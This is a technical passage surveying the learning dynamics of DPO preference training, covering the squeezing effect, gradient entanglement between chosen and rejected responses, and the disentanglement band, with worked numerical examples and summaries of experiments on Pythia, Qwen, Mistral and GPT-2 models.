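Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove two guarantees for multi-class logistic regression, a model that multiplies a fixed list of features by adjustable weights and passes the result through a softmax:

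- The probability of the rejected class falls.
- The probability of the most likely class other than the rejected one rises.

For small steps, the second guarantee also follows from the threshold, $S - p_l$, because a sum of squared probabilities can't exceed the largest probability. If the rejected token is not the most likely one, the threshold is below the largest probability, so the most likely token passes. If the rejected token is the most likely one, the threshold is zero or negative and every other token passes.

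Ren and Sutherland also describe three trends and support them with partly informal arguments. Likely classes tend to gain probability, and unlikely ones tend to lose it. The more peaked the distribution, the fewer classes gain, until only the top one does. The effect is strongest when the rejected class was already improbable. Larger learning rates and larger features amplify these trends.

The formula for small steps agrees with these trends. When all the probabilities are equal, $S$ equals $p_l$, the threshold is zero, and every other token gains by the same amount. When the rejected token is the most likely one, all the others also gain. If "blue" were the rejected token in the table, the log-probabilities of "clear", "grey" and "green" would rise by $0.36c$, $0.25c$ and $0.17c$.

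The threshold also suggests why the problem might be milder with on-policy pairs. When the model samples a token from its own distribution, the token's expected probability is exactly $S$, so a rejected token that the model wrote has a threshold of zero on average. A rejected token from another source will often have a probability below $S$, which raises the threshold, so fewer tokens exceed it.

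An upward push on one token reverses all the signs in the table. Pushing "green" up from 0.01 would take probability from "blue" and give some of it to "clear" and "grey". Ren (2025) summarizes this contrast in a section title of *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, "Positive Gradients Scatter, Negative Unite". The opposing pushes don't balance over a training run, because the upward push weakens as its token becomes more likely. The total size of the gradient is 0.2 for a chosen token at probability 0.9, compared with 1.98 for a rejected token at 0.01.

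### Demonstrations in a small classifier

Ren and Sutherland illustrate the trends with a classifier that has 50 classes, five features and random starting weights. They apply one negative step, with a learning rate of −0.5, in three situations:

- **A flat distribution.** Every class starts near 0.02. Pushing down class 42 spreads its probability evenly over the others.
- **A peaked distribution, with the push on the peak.** Classes 5 to 11 are likely and class 11 is the likeliest. Pushing down class 11 moves its probability to classes 6, 9 and 10 and leaves the rest almost unchanged.
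- **The same peaked distribution, with the push on an unlikely class.** Class 42 starts at about 0.00001. Pushing it down raises class 11 sharply and lowers everything else, including classes 6, 9 and 10.

The pattern is more obvious with 1,000 classes. Ren and Sutherland suggest this may be because the features are larger, which makes the effective step larger, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of vocabulary size.

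They also acknowledge that their proof covers only a negative push acting alone, and that the positive push cancels the squeezing when the chosen and rejected tokens share a context, as in the one-token pair above. They argue that squeezing still dominates when the contexts are dissimilar, but leave the interaction between the two pushes to later work.

### The search for the missing probability

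Ren and Sutherland observed that nearly every response they tracked became less likely during DPO training of language models, and they asked where the probability had gone.

They trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion, on 5,000 preference pairs. The pairs came from HH-RLHF or from UltraFeedback, another public preference dataset. For 500 of the training prompts, they assembled a probe set of other responses to track during training. It included ChatGPT's rewordings of the chosen and rejected responses, answers to unrelated prompts, random English sentences, and the chosen response with its words shuffled.

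The rejected responses fell fastest in probability. The chosen responses rose at first and then fell, but more slowly than their rewordings. Rewordings of the rejected responses fell faster than rewordings of the chosen ones, although the model had trained on neither. So the two opposing pushes clearly affected similar texts too, on top of a general decline.

To find the missing probability, Ren and Sutherland measured what they call the greedy response. At each position along the chosen response, they took the model's current most likely token, then summed the log-probabilities of these tokens. Over eight passes through the data, the average sum rose from −113 to −63. For comparison, supervised fine-tuning raised the log-probability of the chosen responses from about −130 to −90.

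Each token in the greedy response is the most likely one given the preceding words of the chosen response, not the preceding greedy tokens, so the response as a whole is not a text that the model would write. The most likely token at a position can also change during training. The measurement therefore shows how peaked the distributions have become along the chosen response, but does not identify a particular answer that absorbed the probability.

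The measurement is also taken at the chosen response's contexts, where the direct push favours the chosen tokens. If the logits could change independently, those tokens would have gained probability. The sharpening there must involve shared parameters, so the experiment shows the predicted pattern in a setting that the proof doesn't cover.

In a further comparison, the likelihoods of the tracked responses fell faster during DPO after ten passes of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses than after one. This fits the theory, but longer fine-tuning both sharpens the distributions and makes the rejected responses less likely, so the comparison doesn't show which matters more. Ren and Sutherland also tried fine-tuning on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones before DPO, which made the rejected responses more likely and weakened the squeezing.

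They suggest that squeezing may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after too much DPO. Squeezing moves probability to the tokens the model already favoured, which may not form a good answer.

### Later analyses of squeezing

*Gradient-Gated DPO* repeated the measurement with Pythia-410M on HH-RLHF. Log-probability fell by 11.90 for the chosen responses and by 26.35 for the rejected ones. It rose by 5.85 for the most likely tokens and fell by 24.76 for the rest of the distribution.

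Results differed in other models. On the same dataset, the chosen responses fell by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B, which is about the same size. On UltraFeedback, LLaMA-7B's chosen responses gained 1.13. All these models use the same softmax, so the size of the effect must depend on the starting probabilities, the pairs and how the network shares its parameters.

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, explain why squeezing speeds up. They follow the residual, which is the list of probabilities minus the one-hot vector of the target. For small steps with fixed features, one update multiplies the residual by

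$$I - \eta \mu H, \qquad H = \operatorname{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\mu$ is the squared length of the feature list and $H$ is the curvature of the loss in the logits. An upward push has a positive $\eta$ and shrinks the residual. A downward push acts like a negative $\eta$, so the residual grows, and it grows fastest along the directions where $H$ is largest. In the example with "blue" at 0.7, the direction of highest curvature raises "blue" and lowers "clear" and "grey". Luo and colleagues reproduced the pattern with three classes. After training on class 0, they pushed class 1 down. Class 2 fell as well, and only class 0 rose.

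Researchers have applied the same idea to reinforcement learning, where wrong answers also produce downward pushes. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that when training lowers the probability of a sampled token, every other token's logit rises in proportion to its own current probability, so the likeliest alternative gets the largest increase. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the same relation and describes the updates to unlikely alternatives as negligible. That understates the effect, because a token loses probability when its logit rises by less than the average. In the table above, the logit of "clear" rises by $0.20c$ while its log-probability falls by $0.33c$.

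Both derivations differentiate the probability of the rejected token, whereas DPO differentiates its logarithm. The derivative of the probability has an extra factor of $p_l$ that the DPO gradient lacks, so the push in these derivations shrinks as the token becomes less likely.

Squeezing arises because the gradient lowers one logit and also raises the others, raising the likely ones most. *SPS* (2026) instead attributes squeezing to the normalisation alone, using a step that lowers one logit and leaves the others unchanged. Such a step multiplies all the other probabilities by the same factor, so it does not favour any of them. For example, lowering the logit of "green" by 1 would raise "blue" from 0.700 to 0.704 and "clear" from 0.200 to 0.201.

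DPO does limit the push itself, through the weight $\sigma(-m)$, which shrinks as a pair becomes well separated. In *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that this limit is too weak. They study models that handle images as well as text. For pairs with $\sigma(m)$ between 0.8 and 0.99, the weight is between 0.2 and 0.01, and they consider the remaining push on an already unlikely response large enough to do damage.

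Their argument is stronger at the start of training, when every pair has a weight of one half. An off-policy rejected response that the model would almost never write therefore gets the same initial weight as one it writes often, although squeezing is worst for improbable responses.

### Is the loss steeper for the rejected response?

A different explanation for the fall in likelihoods starts from the slope of the loss. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities of the two responses, each divided by its reference probability. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, use the probabilities themselves. With $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ for the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, the slopes are

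$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \pi_w} = -\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{\pi_w}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \pi_l} = \frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{\pi_l}$$

The slope for the rejected response is $\pi_w/\pi_l$ times as steep as the slope for the chosen one. As the rejected probability approaches zero, the chosen slope also approaches zero, and the rejected slope grows without limit if $\beta$ is below 1.

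Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises the probability of chosen ones. They offer no experiments. Yan and colleagues draw three conclusions, which they call the 3D-properties:

- **Drastic drop.** The likelihood of the rejected response changes much faster than that of the chosen one.
- **Degradation.** Training gradually stops improving the chosen response and only suppresses the rejected one.
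- **Dispersion.** Both likelihoods fall, and the probability moves to responses outside the data.

The derivatives are correct, but they do not describe the step that training takes. Gradient descent doesn't adjust probabilities directly. It adjusts parameters, or logits in the simplified setting, and the chain rule multiplies each slope by the rate at which the probability responds to them. That rate is

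$$\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial z} = \pi \, \frac{\partial \log \pi}{\partial z}$$

The factor $\pi$ cancels the $1/\pi$ in the slope. Both responses are left with the weight $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, however small the rejected probability becomes.

If a chosen token has probability 0.5 and a rejected one has probability 0.001 after the same context, the slopes at the start of training with $\beta = 0.1$ are 0.1 and 50, a ratio of 500. The step still raises the chosen logit and lowers the rejected one by the same small amount, $c$. The chosen probability rises by about $0.25c$ and the rejected one falls by only about $0.0015c$. In logarithms, the chosen token gains about $0.5c$ and the rejected one loses about $1.5c$. The rejected token's log-probability changes about three times as much because of the softmax normalisation, not because of the difference in slopes.

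The choice of coordinates can even reverse the comparison. Suppose the chosen response starts at a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one at −48. Yan and colleagues measure the slope of the loss with respect to the probabilities, which makes it about seven times steeper for the chosen response. Feng and colleagues use the ratios to the reference model, which makes the two slopes equal. The model, the loss and the next training step are the same in both cases.

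Yan and colleagues also trained a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the preference data. The chosen responses became more likely at first and later less likely, while the two unseen responses became more likely. In this network each response is a single output, so the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt share one softmax. If each logit could change independently, the chosen response would have become more likely at every step. The later decline must therefore come from the network's shared parameters, not from the steep slope.

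They describe the lost probability as dispersing randomly over unseen responses. Squeezing instead predicts that it moves towards responses that already had high probability under the model. An experiment with only two unseen responses can't distinguish these two accounts, but the rise of the greedy response in Ren and Sutherland's runs favours squeezing.

Yan and colleagues argue that reward models escape the 3D-properties because their gradients are balanced. But they differentiate the reward model's loss with respect to its scores and DPO's loss with respect to probabilities. DPO's gradients are just as balanced when taken with respect to its implicit rewards. They did find that a reward model's accuracy on HH-RLHF was steadier during training than DPO's, but the comparison of gradients doesn't explain this. A more relevant difference is that a reward model's scores do not have to pass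 through a softmax over all possible responses.

Their tests with larger models compared on-policy with off-policy pairs. They trained Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters on mathematics problems and had GPT-4 grade the answers. Each on-policy pair consisted of the best and worst of eight of the model's own attempts. For off-policy pairs, they used the dataset's solutions as chosen responses and answers from Qwen1.5-7B as rejected ones. The table gives the share of answers with full marks, averaged over two test sets.

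| Training pairs | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Both on-policy | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Chosen off-policy, rejected on-policy | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Chosen on-policy, rejected off-policy | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Both off-policy | 26.8% | 46.6% |

The 13B model's accuracy dropped below its starting point whenever the rejected responses were off-policy, as squeezing would predict. The 33B model did not follow this pattern, since its second-best result came from entirely off-policy pairs. The sources also differed in the quality and style of their answers, so even the 13B results can't be attributed to the probability of the rejected responses alone.

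## Why both likelihoods can rise or fall together

If the logits were free parameters, a small DPO step on one pair would raise the likelihood of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one. But the two responses share model parameters, so an update meant to change the likelihood of one can also change the other's. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement. A short calculation shows when it makes both likelihoods rise or fall together.

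### The change in each log-probability

The chosen gradient $g_w$ and the rejected gradient $g_l$ are vectors with one entry per trainable parameter. The inner product $\langle a, b \rangle$ of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The inner product of a vector $a$ with itself is its squared norm, $\|a\|^2$.

When the parameters change by a small amount $\Delta\theta$, the log-probability of a response changes by approximately the inner product of its gradient with $\Delta\theta$. This is a first-order Taylor expansion, which ignores terms that depend on the square of the step. For one pair, the DPO step is $\Delta\theta = C(g_w - g_l)$, where $C = \eta\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ combines the learning rate with the weight from the DPO gradient. Substituting this step gives

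$$\Delta \log \pi_w \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_l \approx C\big(\langle g_w, g_l \rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. In the formula for the chosen response, $\|g_w\|^2$ is the effect of its own upward push, and the inner product is the side effect of pushing the rejected response down. If the inner product is positive, the parameter changes that lower the rejected response also lower the chosen one. In the same way, the changes that raise the chosen response also raise the rejected one.

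The one-token pair "blue" and "green" from the previous section is a special case. With free logits, its squared norms are 0.36 and 1.16 and its inner product is −0.24, which again gives changes of +0.60 and −1.40. Because the inner product is negative, pushing the chosen response up also lowers the likelihood of the rejected one, and pushing the rejected response down also raises the likelihood of the chosen one. If the inner product is zero, each response's likelihood changes only because of its own push, as Kim and colleagues assume in their theorem.

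*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the corresponding formulas for probabilities, which have an extra factor of $\pi_w$ or $\pi_l$. The factor is positive, so it changes the size of each movement but not its direction.

### Why the gap still widens

Subtracting the rejected change from the chosen change gives the change in the gap between the two log-probabilities:

$$\Delta(\log \pi_w - \log \pi_l) \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - 2\langle g_w, g_l \rangle + \|g_l\|^2\big) = C\,\|g_w - g_l\|^2$$

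A squared length cannot be negative, so to first order the gap never shrinks. It stays the same only if the two gradients are identical. The implicit reward margin grows by $\beta$ times as much as the gap.

A small step on one pair therefore cannot lower the chosen response's likelihood while raising the rejected one's. If both likelihoods fall, the chosen response's cannot fall further than the rejected one's.

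### Three cases

The following examples give the changes in units of $C$.

| Squared norm, chosen | Squared norm, rejected | Inner product | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 1 | +8 | −3 | +11 |

A rejected response can become more likely even though the loss pushes its likelihood down. Suppose the log-probability gradients of the chosen and rejected responses have squared norms of 9 and 4, and an inner product of 5. The update against the rejected response lowers its log-probability by 4, but the update for the chosen response raises it by 5, so it rises by 1. If the norms are swapped, the chosen response's log-probability falls by 1, because its own update raises it by 4 and the update against the rejected response lowers it by 5.

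The chosen response's likelihood rises if the inner product of the two gradients is smaller than $\|g_w\|^2$, and the rejected response's likelihood falls if it is smaller than $\|g_l\|^2$. The inner product cannot exceed the product of the gradients' lengths, so it cannot exceed both squared norms. Both likelihoods can therefore rise only if the chosen gradient is longer, and both can fall only if the rejected gradient is longer. If the lengths are equal, the chosen likelihood rises and the rejected likelihood falls, unless the gradients are identical.

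The same increase in the gap can come with very different changes in likelihood. If the gradients stayed constant until the gap had grown by 10, which is a margin of 1 at $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen response's log-likelihood would rise by 13.3 in the example where both rise, fall by 3.3 where both fall, and rise by 7.3 where they separate. The gap also grows more slowly when the two responses have similar gradients, by 3 per step in the first two examples compared with 11 in the third.

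A token's gradient on the logits shrinks as the token becomes more likely. If DPO begins by separating the responses, the chosen gradient should therefore become shorter relative to the rejected one. That raises the chance that both likelihoods will fall later in training. This would fit Ren and Sutherland's runs, where the likelihood of the chosen responses rose at first and then fell.

### DPO on Reddit summaries

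Yuan and colleagues used instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B for their two DPO runs on the TL;DR summaries, without supervised fine-tuning on the summaries first. They set $\beta$ to 0.1 and the learning rate to 0.000005, and trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

For Mistral 7B, the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses in the evaluation pairs both rose overall, especially towards the end of training, while for Llama-3 8B both fell. The paper later says that DPO on Mistral tends to lower both, which conflicts with its labelled plot and caption. The curves fluctuate from step to step, so this statement may refer to stretches in which both fell. Yuan and colleagues also saw the two log-probabilities move together in other Llama models, in Gemma 2 9B, and on UltraFeedback.

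They also measured the cosine between the chosen and rejected gradients, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. A cosine of 1 means the gradients point in the same direction, and a cosine of 0 means they are perpendicular. On TL;DR, the cosines for both models were roughly between 0.8 and 0.9.

At such high cosines, a small difference in gradient length is enough to make the likelihoods move together. With a cosine of 0.9, both fall if the rejected gradient is more than 11% longer than the chosen one. If entanglement within single pairs explains why both likelihoods rose on Mistral and fell on Llama, the chosen gradients should usually have been longer on Mistral and the rejected gradients longer on Llama. The paper plots the cosines but not the relative lengths, so it does not test this explanation.

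The evaluation pairs also complicate the interpretation, because the model did not train on them. For a response $y$ outside the training pair, with gradient $g_y$, the expansion gives

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \approx C\big(\langle g_y, g_w \rangle - \langle g_y, g_l \rangle\big)$$

The likelihoods of two evaluation responses with similar gradients tend to rise or fall together, whatever the training step. If the step pointed in a random direction, the likelihoods of two responses whose gradients had a cosine of 0.85 would move in the same direction about 82% of the time. Much of the joint movement on evaluation pairs might therefore occur under any loss, including supervised fine-tuning.

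### Unequal weights and the disentanglement band

Other losses multiply the two gradients by different weights, $d_w$ and $d_l$. The same expansion then gives

$$\Delta \log \pi_w \approx \eta\big(d_w\|g_w\|^2 - d_l\langle g_w, g_l \rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_l \approx \eta\big(d_w\langle g_w, g_l \rangle - d_l\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

Chen and colleagues use these equations to find the weights that separate the two likelihoods. Suppose both weights are positive and the cosine between the gradients, $\rho$, is also positive. The chosen response does not fall and the rejected response does not rise if

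$$\rho\,\frac{\|g_l\|}{\|g_w\|} \;\le\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|g_l\|}{\|g_w\|}$$

This interval is called the disentanglement band. Both likelihoods fall if $d_w/d_l$ is below the lower threshold and rise if it is above the upper one. When the cosine is zero or negative, neither update counteracts the other, so any positive weights raise the chosen likelihood and lower the rejected one.

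For the pair with squared norms of 9 and 4 and an inner product of 5, the thresholds are 5/9 and 4/5, or about 0.56 and 0.80. DPO's ratio is always 1, which is above both thresholds, so both likelihoods rise. With the rejected weight fixed at 1, varying the chosen weight gives the following changes, in units of the learning rate.

| Chosen weight | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Gap |
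|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −3.20 | −3.00 | −0.20 |
| 0.50 | −0.50 | −1.50 | +1.00 |
| 0.67 | +1.00 | −0.67 | +1.67 |
| 1.00 | +4.00 | +1.00 | +3.00 |
| 2.00 | +13.00 | +6.00 | +7.00 |

In this case, the rejected response's likelihood falls only if the loss gives the chosen response less weight than DPO does. If the norms were swapped, the band would run from 1.25 to 1.80, and the chosen response would need more weight than DPO gives it.

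At a chosen weight of 0.20, the gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities shrinks. A small step still lowers the loss, because a loss with unequal weights depends on more than this gap. The gap is guaranteed to widen when the weights are equal, but not for all unequal weights. Inside the band, it cannot shrink because the chosen log-probability does not fall and the rejected one does not rise.

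The upper threshold is $1/\rho^2$ times the lower one, so the band is $2|\log \rho|$ wide on a logarithmic scale. Because DPO's ratio is fixed at 1, the cosine also determines how much the two gradients can differ in length before DPO moves both likelihoods in the same direction.

| Cosine $\rho$ | Band width, $2\lvert\log\rho\rvert$ | Upper threshold divided by lower | Relative length of the rejected gradient at which DPO separates the likelihoods |
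|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4.61 | 100 | 0.10 to 10 |
| 0.50 | 1.39 | 4.0 | 0.50 to 2.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.56 | 0.80 to 1.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.23 | 0.90 to 1.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.99 to 1.01 |

The centre of the band on the logarithmic scale is at $d_w/d_l = \|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$. At this ratio, the weights compensate for the gradients' different lengths, so both pushes move the parameters equally far. Chen and colleagues recommend this ratio because it leaves the most room for fluctuations in either direction.

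Even at the centre, both changes are proportional to $1 - \rho$. With a cosine of 0.9, they are a tenth as large as they would be for perpendicular gradients with the same lengths and weights. Better weights can therefore make the chosen likelihood rise and the rejected one fall, but the two will still separate slowly if the gradients are nearly parallel. The gradients tend to be more alike when the responses share much of their wording.

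Chen and colleagues also attribute the squeezing effect to the drag from the rejected gradient. This drag can explain why the chosen response becomes less likely, but the equations include only two responses, so they cannot show why the most likely tokens gain probability. Explaining that gain requires the softmax or the gradients of the responses that become more likely.

### Trajectories under three losses

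Chen and colleagues compared the band with the likelihoods in training runs on four models, ranging from Pythia-410M to Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Three of the losses illustrate the different regimes:

- DPO gives both gradients the same weight.
- CPO, or contrastive preference optimization, drops the reference model and adds a term that rewards a high chosen log-probability. Its rejected weight is $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the log-probabilities, and its chosen weight is the same plus a constant $\lambda$.
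- DIL-BCE, a loss derived from imitation learning, treats the responses separately. Its chosen weight is $\sigma(-a_w)$ and its rejected weight is $\sigma(a_l)$, where $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the log-ratios of the two responses to the reference model.

Under DPO on Pythia-410M, the ratio of the weights was repeatedly below the lower threshold, and both likelihoods fell. DPO's ratio is always 1, so the threshold must have risen above 1 as the gradients changed. The pattern was clearer on Pythia-2.8B, where the chosen likelihood fell over long stretches of training. It was milder on Qwen2.5-7B, where the ratio was sometimes inside the band and sometimes outside it, and the chosen likelihood fell slowly.

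DPO lowered both likelihoods when Chen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, but both rose overall in the Mistral run by Yuan and colleagues. Chen and colleagues started from a base version and Yuan and colleagues from an instruction-tuned one, and only Yuan and colleagues used the TL;DR dataset. The loss and the model family are therefore not enough to predict whether the likelihoods will rise or fall.

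CPO had the opposite problem on the Pythia models. Even when the cosine was small and the band was wide, its ratio often reached or passed the upper threshold, and both likelihoods rose. This is because CPO gives the chosen response a much larger weight than the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the chosen weight is 21 times the rejected weight when the two log-probabilities are equal. When the chosen log-probability is 20 higher, it is about 85 times as large, because the rejected weight has shrunk while $\lambda$ has stayed the same.

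DIL-BCE stayed inside the band, close to its centre, and lowered the rejected likelihood while preserving the chosen one. Its ratio of chosen to rejected weight starts at 1, like DPO's, but changes when both log-ratios move together. If both fall to −2, the chosen weight becomes 0.88 and the rejected weight 0.12, a ratio of 7.4, so the update puts more weight on raising the chosen response. If both rise to +2, the ratio drops to 0.14, and the update puts more weight on lowering the rejected one. DPO lacks this correction because adding the same amount to both log-ratios leaves its weights unchanged.

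Using separate loss terms for the chosen and rejected responses does not guarantee that training will lower the rejected likelihood while preserving the chosen one. Direct density ratio optimization (DDRO) also has separate terms, but it failed to do this on Pythia-2.8B, where its ratio was visibly outside the band.

The agreement between the band and the likelihoods is reassuring but unsurprising, because the band follows algebraically from the expansion. The runs mainly test whether the expansion is still a useful approximation over real training steps. To save time, Chen and colleagues also approximated the gradient lengths, using only the output layer or the last trainable adapter layers. On Mistral-7B, using all the trainable parameters gave a band of similar width that followed the same trend.

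### Larger steps, batches and adaptive optimisers

The equations describe one small step of plain gradient descent on a single pair. They leave out some terms, which can determine whether a response's likelihood rises or falls when its own push and the side effect nearly cancel. The gradients also change after each step, so the equations cannot predict a whole run from its starting point. Chen and colleagues use them only to find the direction of change at a given moment. In a CPO run on Mistral-7B, they rescaled the weights to keep the ratio near the centre of the band, a method they call reward calibration. Both likelihoods still fell together for short intervals, although the ratio was mostly inside the band.

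Real training also combines many pairs in each step. For pair $i$ in a batch of $B$ pairs, the chosen change is

$$\Delta \log \pi_w^{(i)} \approx \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} C_j\,\big\langle g_w^{(i)},\; g_w^{(j)} - g_l^{(j)} \big\rangle$$

where $C_j$ is the learning rate times the DPO weight of pair $j$. Only one term comes from the pair itself. In a batch of 32, the size that Chen and colleagues used, suppose a pair's own term would raise its chosen log-probability by 4 and each of the other 31 terms would lower it by 0.2. The terms add up to −2.2, so the chosen response becomes less likely even though its own pair satisfies the condition for it to rise. Kim and colleagues saw a similar reversal when they replaced a step on a single pair with a joint step on all their pairs.

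A small step still lowers the average loss over the batch, so the sum of the gaps, weighted by $C_j$, cannot shrink. But the gap for an individual pair can shrink if the updates from other pairs reduce it by more than its own update increases it.

Measured falls in likelihood suggest how much the other pairs might matter. In the Pythia-410M run in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, the chosen log-probability fell 0.45 times as far as the rejected one. Write $q$ for this ratio. Eliminating the gradient lengths from the two DPO equations shows that a pair's own update can produce a ratio of $q$ only if

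$$\rho \ge \frac{2\sqrt{q}}{1+q}$$

For a ratio of 0.45, the cosine must be at least 0.93. This is higher than the cosines Yuan and colleagues found on TL;DR, although the models and data were different. The gradients may have been unusually similar in the Pythia run, but updates for other pairs probably contributed too. *Gradient-Gated DPO* measured the changes on held-out pairs, whose likelihoods could change only through training on other examples.

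*GAW-PO* decides which rejected tokens to protect from the downward push by comparing each token's gradient with the paired chosen gradient and with the average chosen gradient over the dataset. In a further test, *GAW-PO* divided the chosen gradients into four groups and used each group's average instead of the dataset-wide one. The mean benchmark score rose from 47.82 to 47.94. With two groups it fell, so the experiment offers little evidence that finer comparisons help.

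Adaptive optimisers change the direction of the step as well as its size. AdamW, which Chen and colleagues used, rescales each parameter's step separately, as RMSprop does. Suppose a model has two parameters, the chosen gradient is (2, 1) and the rejected gradient is (3, 0). Plain gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction (−1, 1), which lowers the chosen log-probability by 1 and the rejected one by 3. If the optimiser makes the first parameter move only a quarter as far, the direction becomes (−0.25, 1). The chosen log-probability then rises by 0.5 and the rejected one falls by 0.75, although the loss and both gradients are the same.

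The conditions for separation still hold with fixed scaling factors if every inner product and squared norm includes those factors. A band's thresholds can therefore be wrong if they are calculated from unscaled gradient lengths. AdamW also carries part of its earlier gradients into each step, so the change in a response's likelihood depends partly on pairs from previous batches.

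## Which pairs of responses interfere most

A DPO step lowers the chosen likelihood when the chosen and rejected gradients overlap strongly and the rejected gradient is longer. Computing both gradients for every pair in a large dataset takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for simpler features of a pair that predict the fall. In *Smaug* (2024), Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues pointed to edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one response into the other. They showed in controlled settings that the chosen likelihood can fall when this distance is small, as it is for two solutions to a maths problem that differ in one digit.

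Several later papers also attribute interference to pairs of similar responses, but *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that they measure similarity in different ways. The choice of measure matters because edit distance is a poor predictor of interference on ordinary preference data.

### One changed token in the middle of a response

Yuan and colleagues calculated how one DPO step changes each token of the chosen response when the two responses differ in a single token. Suppose the chosen response is "It has a positive sentiment" and the rejected one is "It has a negative sentiment". The effect depends on the token's position:

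- Before the changed token, the two gradients cancel, as they did for "The sky is", so these tokens keep their probabilities.
- At the changed token, the log-probability of "positive" rises by $c(1 - p_w + p_l)$, as it did for "blue" in the earlier example. Here $c$ is again the learning rate times the DPO weight, and $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the probabilities of "positive" and "negative". (The theorem in the main text has the two probabilities the other way round, but the appendix agrees with this formula, and the token rises in both versions.)
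- After the changed token, the shared tokens become less likely.

The falls in the last part depend on two assumptions. One is that a change to the logits in one context carries over in full to the other. Yuan and colleagues combine the two gradients position by position, as if this were true. If the logits in each context could change independently, pushing "sentiment" down after "negative" would have no effect on "sentiment" after "positive".

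The other assumption comes from Pal and colleagues. Let $q^w$ be the model's probabilities for the next token after the chosen wording, and $q^l$ its probabilities after the rejected wording. The shared token $j$ must be at least as likely after the chosen wording, and every other token must be at most as likely. The change in the shared token's log-probability in the chosen response is

$$\Delta \log q^w_j \approx c\Big[(1 - q^w_j)(q^l_j - q^w_j) - \sum_{i \neq j} q^w_i\,(q^l_i - q^w_i)\Big]$$

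Under the assumption, neither term in the brackets can be positive, because a token's gradient shrinks as the token becomes more likely. The shared token is more likely after the chosen wording, so its upward push there is weaker than its downward push after the rejected wording. The assumption seems plausible for a model that has already trained on the chosen responses, but it isn't guaranteed. If the shared tokens were more likely after the rejected wording, their likelihood would rise under the same formula.

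The falls can also be small. Suppose the model gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.9 after "positive" and 0.8 after "negative", with "tone" as the only alternative. The log-probability of "sentiment" then falls by $0.02c$ in the chosen response and by $0.04c$ in the rejected one. If "positive" and "negative" start out equally likely, "positive" gains $1c$, and 50 such shared tokens would cancel the gain. Once "positive" has reached 0.95 and "negative" has dropped to 0.05, the gain is only $0.10c$, and five shared tokens are enough to cancel it. A long shared ending is therefore most likely to cancel the gain after the model has learned the difference between the two responses.

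### A test with four response formats

Yuan and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 small, using tweets labeled positive or negative. The chosen response gave the tweet's true sentiment, and the rejected response gave the opposite. They fine-tuned the model and then ran DPO with four formats.

| Format | Chosen response to a happy tweet |
|---|---|
| Single token | Positive |
| Short suffix | Positive sentiment |
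| Long suffix | Positive sentiment based on my judgement |
| Prefix and suffix | It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement |

The chosen log-probability rose only in the single-token format. It fell with the short suffix and fell further with the long one, as the theorem predicts. The cosine between the chosen and rejected gradients soon became negative in the single-token format. It was positive with a suffix, and higher for the longer suffix.

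In the format with a prefix and a suffix, the gradients for the tokens "positive" and "negative" pointed in partly opposite directions. The gradients for the tokens that the two responses shared were much more alike, with cosines close to 1 in some cases. The entanglement in this test therefore came from the shared tokens, not from the contrast that the pair is meant to teach.

The first-order condition predicts that the chosen likelihood will rise when the inner product of the two gradients is below the squared norm of the chosen gradient. This was true in both suffix formats, yet the chosen likelihood fell. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation is too loose here. Other pairs might also have contributed, since the condition covers only a pair's own update, and the chosen response to a happy tweet is the rejected response to a sad one.

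### Hidden embeddings and token unembeddings

Razin and colleagues found that the chosen response's likelihood could fall even when each response was a single token and the two tokens differed, so shared wording can't be the whole explanation. They trace this fall to the network's last stage, which computes the logits.

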